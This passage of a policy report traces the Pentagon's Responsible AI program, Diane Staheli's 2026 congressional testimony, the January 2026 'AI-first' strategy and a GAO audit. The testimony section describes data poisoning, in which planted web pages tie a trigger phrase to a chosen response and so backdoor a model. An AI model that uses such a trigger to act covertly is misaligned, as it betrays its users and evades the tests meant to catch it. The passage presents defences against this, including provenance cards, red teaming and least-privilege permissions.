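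A fair test would compare similar projects with and without the process. DoD could introduce the Toolkit in some offices before others, choosing the order by lot. Comparing teams that chose to use the voluntary toolkit with the rest would be unfair, since well-run teams are more likely to volunteer. DoD would have to measure the time from an approved need to regular use by the intended unit, along with staff hours, repairs and failures after release. It would also have to include canceled projects, because if the Toolkit led teams to drop their worst projects early, the remaining projects would look faster even if the process had slowed every one of them.

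Neither Johnson and Hanna nor Brooks reported such a comparison. Both presentations list "empirical tracking of how RAI influences mission success" among the Toolkit's priorities but give no results. The Defense Innovation Unit's vendor trial did not provide a comparison either. In 2024, the claim that Responsible AI speeds delivery was therefore still a plausible hypothesis. That was a weak position for an office whose processes a 2026 strategy would treat as obstacles.

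The CDAO's own material supports the objection that assessments add work. In the development stage, teams must check that they and their vendor have budgeted for 11 activities, including continuous monitoring, routine audits, user training and plans for retirement. A competent team would do some of these anyway, so Responsible AI does not add all of this work. But Johnson and Hanna acknowledged that existing assessments "can overwhelm a small team," and they made keeping the Toolkit lightweight one of its design goals. In its guidance, however, the CDAO tells even small teams to go thoroughly through all the steps and roles.

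The best reply is that the effort should grow with the risk. A system that only finds the official page on housing benefits might need only the LITE version, while one that tells people whether they qualify should go through the full assessment. The break-even calculation supports this, because serious faults are more likely and more expensive in the second system. The CDAO had gates, filters and a method of scoring risk to support this approach, but tailoring the questions to a project's risk profile was still a planned feature in August 2024. Teams also score their own risks, and a team in a hurry has a reason to score them low, so someone outside the project should decide which version it has to use.

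### NATO and the White House

While at the CDAO, Staheli was also the first US representative on NATO's Data and AI Review Board, according to Constellation Research's biography. NATO (2022) announced the board that October to help members put the alliance's six principles for responsible AI into practice. Five largely match DoD's, and the sixth is lawfulness. Members faced much the same problem as DoD's components, but it was harder because they are sovereign states. Brooks reported that DoD had helped develop a NATO version of the Toolkit, which could allow allies to examine one another's systems using the same questions. The available accounts do not describe Staheli's part in that work.

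Staheli then moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as assistant director for AI applications, leading work on AI research for public missions and on managing AI risk. The exact date is unclear, but a USGIF biography updated in March 2023 still listed Staheli as Chief of Responsible AI, and Johnson was acting chief by February 20, 2024. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Diane Staheli Bio* (2026), Staheli also worked at the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

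## Staheli's later testimony, a new strategy and an audit, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 DoD placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, which ended the office's direct reporting line to the deputy secretary. Five months later, DoD changed what it meant by "responsible AI."

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page strategy that committed the Department of War (2026) to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight.

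Hegseth dealt with Responsible AI in a single paragraph, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." It said DoD must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less "objectively truthful," and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." A usage policy lists what an AI company forbids its customers to do with its model. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying AI. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

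This hardly defines Responsible AI, which since 2020 had meant things DoD itself had to do, such as testing a system, documenting it and being able to switch it off. The two new requirements concern what a supplier has done to its model or written in its terms. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage doesn't answer prompts and may not come with a usage policy, so it could meet both requirements without anyone having tested it.

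The rest of the strategy is mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He launched seven "pace-setting projects," each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution." Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to DoD's three million staff. The CDAO must measure how quickly the projects deploy AI and arrange for vendors' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

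Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes problems with authorizations to operate, testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. That weakens one of the CDAO's arguments for the Toolkit, that a team's records would help it get an authorization to operate. A team that can get the authorization quickly without the records has less reason to keep them.

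Supporters see delay as a danger in itself. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth argued that commercial models keep becoming more capable and robust, so a unit with last year's model has a worse tool. He also wanted operators to try AI in the field and report back within days. This has some merit because operators will find faults that no test engineer thought of. But Hegseth set the same pace for software that drafts memos and software that helps choose targets, and the argument is much weaker for targeting software, where the first fault could kill someone.

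The case against usage policies is stronger. Supporters of a lawful operation can reasonably say that commanders and elected officials, not a software company, should decide whether to carry it out. This fits the "responsible" principle, which makes DoD's own people answerable for using AI. But lawfulness is a minimum, and DoD adopted the principles to ask for more. Defense One (2026) objected that "any lawful use" would hold AI only to the legal standard DoD applies to force in general. It called the ethics principles "conspicuously absent" from the strategy and warned that commanders could interpret human control over weapons differently, or ignore it.

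Dalton, a critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, called the 90-day deadline for benchmarks "unrealistic." Dalton also feared that "any lawful use" would let contractors do as they liked with intelligence data. That seems to be a misreading, because Hegseth introduced the phrase to remove limits on DoD's use of a vendor's model. But Dalton raised a good question about the CDAO's power under the strategy to order the release of any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose. If someone misuses an AI system trained on that data, it is unclear whether the office that collected the data, the CDAO or the contractor should be held responsible.

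### Whether the five principles still apply

The five principles still stand on paper, since Hegseth's strategy did not mention them and so neither withdrew nor amended them. He came closer to withdrawing them in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas on January 12. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026), and he also attacked "social justice infusions." "Equitable" is one of the principles, but its text is about minimizing unintended bias. A recognition system that mistakes one country's ambulances for armored vehicles has that kind of bias, and correcting it would make the military more effective.

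In March 2026, the Department of the Air Force still had the Pathway and the 2021 memorandum on Responsible AI on its website. In October, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach for implementing the ethical principles, and it treated Hegseth's paragraph as a clarification of that approach.

The principles are less protected than they were, however. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. The principles rest on a secretary's 2020 memorandum, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive a testing rule that implements the "reliable" principle. An official who skipped such a test to save time could also cite a secretary's newer instructions.

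### Staheli's testimony from Lincoln Laboratory

On April 30, 2026, Staheli testified at a hearing on China's data strategy before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By then, Staheli had returned to MIT Lincoln Laboratory as a senior member of the technical staff in its cybersecurity and information sciences division. According to the Commission's biography, Staheli had also been a visiting research fellow at NIST, whose risk framework the CDAO used in building the Toolkit.

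Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that China's cheap, open models and its factories reinforce each other. Factories that adopt the models produce data about machines and their failures, which developers can use to train better models. The written testimony does not mention Hegseth's strategy or DoD's five principles, though several of its recommendations resemble the principles.

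Much of the testimony concerned data poisoning, in which an attacker publishes material where an AI developer is likely to collect training data. In Staheli's example, the attacker's pages link an unusual phrase, "symphonic paradox," to a particular response. Once the model is in use, the attacker types the phrase and gets that response, which might be propaganda or sensitive information. The model may otherwise perform normally, so standard tests can miss the problem. Staheli told the commissioners that 250 documents could be enough to poison a model, citing recent research. Many American developers also train on overlapping web data, so one attack could affect several models that appear to be independent.

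Staheli's main remedy was for developers to disclose where their training data came from. They would publish data cards or model cards stating at least the broad sources of the data and how they collected and filtered it. Such a card would not reveal 250 bad pages among billions, but once someone had found them, buyers could work out which models were exposed. The "traceable" principle is stricter, since it requires data sources that an auditor can examine. Staheli accepted that full datasets would often remain trade secrets, so for a commercial model a summary may be the most an auditor can get.

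Staheli said that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks and that small changes to a prompt can change a score. She said the field needed "truly independent, impartial evaluators," such as public bodies or accredited third parties, who would publish their methods and results. She later told the commissioners that there was still no testing regime to help buyers identify the right measures for a specific application. The "reliable" principle calls for testing within a system's defined uses, so a high score on a general benchmark does not meet it.

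The CDAO's deadline for objectivity benchmarks passed three weeks before the hearing. Staheli did not discuss those benchmarks, but the warning that designers' preferences can shape a test applies especially to them, because people often disagree about whether an answer on a political subject is objective, whereas they can agree on whether code runs.

Staheli also recommended red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. AI agents could do some of the searching while people review what they find. For agents in use, Staheli recommended least-privilege permissions, which give each agent access only to the tools, data and environments it needs. For example, an agent that schedules aircraft maintenance would have no access to personnel files. Isolation, monitoring and logs would help contain and detect misbehavior. These measures are close in purpose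 to the "governable" principle, which requires that people be able to disengage a system that misbehaves, but permissions also limit the damage before anyone notices the misbehavior. Permissions matter more under a strategy that promotes agents for everything from office work to combat.

Some of Staheli's remarks fit the strategy well. Staheli said in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), that defense contractors and startups sometimes find it hard to get government mission data. They need this data to build their products and to check that the products are reliable and suit the mission. A company that has tested its image recognition only on clear commercial photographs cannot know how it will perform with a military sensor in a dust storm. Staheli wanted better channels for sharing such data, and the CDAO's new power to release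 data could provide one, at least for companies with security clearances.

The Commission's vice chair, Michael Kuiken, asked whether the government should be content with AI that is "good enough." Staheli replied that national security requires the best frontier models, to avoid technological surprise, and that cost is a main factor in adoption across the wider economy. Staheli also stressed matching the technology to the use. Staheli did not make the CDAO's argument that responsible AI speeds delivery, either in the written testimony or at the hearing.

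### A presidential memorandum and GAO's audit

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable," with clear lines of accountability. This language overlaps with three of DoD's principles, "responsible," "reliable" and "governable," though the fact sheet does not mention the principles. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, an AI system that troops depend on, and it requires agencies to bring in models from several vendors. Buying from several vendors protects DoD if one of them withdraws, but less against poisoned data if, as Staheli warned, the vendors all trained on the same web pages.

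The president also ordered DoD to update its directive on autonomous weapons. If the new version no longer requires weapons developers to show how they will follow the five principles, they will have much less reason to use the Toolkit.

GAO published its audit, which a Senate committee had requested, on October 14 after two years of work. It surveyed 10 components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that handle military intelligence, mapping and imagery, and threats from weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one AI use case, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI.

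The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes, and GAO updated its summaries of the cases through March 2026. The survey answers therefore describe practice under the old policy, and Hegseth's strategy cannot have caused the gaps in them.

| What GAO asked about | Answers from the 10 components |
|---|---|
| Any step to apply the governance tenet to the use case | 10 had taken at least one |
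| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said the use case had none |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |

The components did best at creating committees and worse at work on the systems themselves. Four of the ten had not identified risks, which is the first step in the Toolkit's assessment. Three could not tell GAO whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs, although both "reliable" and "governable" depend on someone noticing when a system goes wrong. The answers do not show how well the systems work, since a component can identify a risk and then do nothing about it.

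According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. In May 2026, DoD announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. Unless the tools had become available by then, teams would have had powerful models on those networks without the tools to assess them. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Staheli had proposed data and model cards to address much the same problem.

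CDAO officials told GAO that the number of systems to oversee was probably higher than the 378 use cases they had reported.

The Working Council lapsed in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risk. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their tasks under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while setting up its own governance. GAO warned that without a charter the council "is at risk of lapsing again."

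A lack of staff probably explains much of this. In 2023, DoD authorized the CDAO's 10 Responsible AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but seven were still empty in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move under Michael. Three people could not easily run a department-wide council, maintain the Toolkit and follow up on 29 unfinished lines of effort.

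GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's workforce needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. DoD replied by email that it agreed with both new recommendations, and GAO set no date for completing them. Earlier agreements have not always produced much progress. By September 2025, for example, DoD had given GAO no further information about its 2024 plan for identifying its AI workforce.

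Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." He reasoned that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. This argument is a sensible way to defend the division's work to leaders who want results, but it does not show that the work speeds up delivery.

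### New contract terms and a new name

On October 20, six days after the audit, DoD's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on buying large language models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the guidance carries out a 2025 executive order requiring "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

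Tenaglia told buyers that compliance is mandatory. He supplied a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, standard wording for solicitations and clauses for the final contract. Components can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. Buyers must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, though Tenaglia acknowledges that a reseller will usually know less about a model than its developer.

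The five principles lacked this kind of mandatory requirement, since both the contract language that General Shanahan proposed in 2020 and the Toolkit were optional. The guidance may bring some of the same benefits as the principles. A model that indicates when its answers are uncertain is safer to rely on, and a buyer who is already demanding documents from a vendor could also ask about training data. But the guidance applies to language models, so it doesn't cover a system that recognizes targets in images, and a politically neutral model can still fail at the job DoD bought it for.

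On November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. In September, President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The new name does not mark a technical milestone or alter existing AI regulations. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes," according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). According to the announcement, existing operational programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue.

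The office has since become less open about its leadership and structure. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its new website named only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had listed more officials. DoD would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and control. Savan Kong, formerly DoD's chief experience officer, said that who runs such a program "isn't a minor detail." DoD also would not describe the office's current structure.

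Neither Newsroom America's account of the announcement nor Vincent's article mentions the Responsible AI division or the Toolkit, and the present status of both is unclear. In its October audit, GAO still listed the division among the offices that carry out Responsible AI. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task had been to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers.
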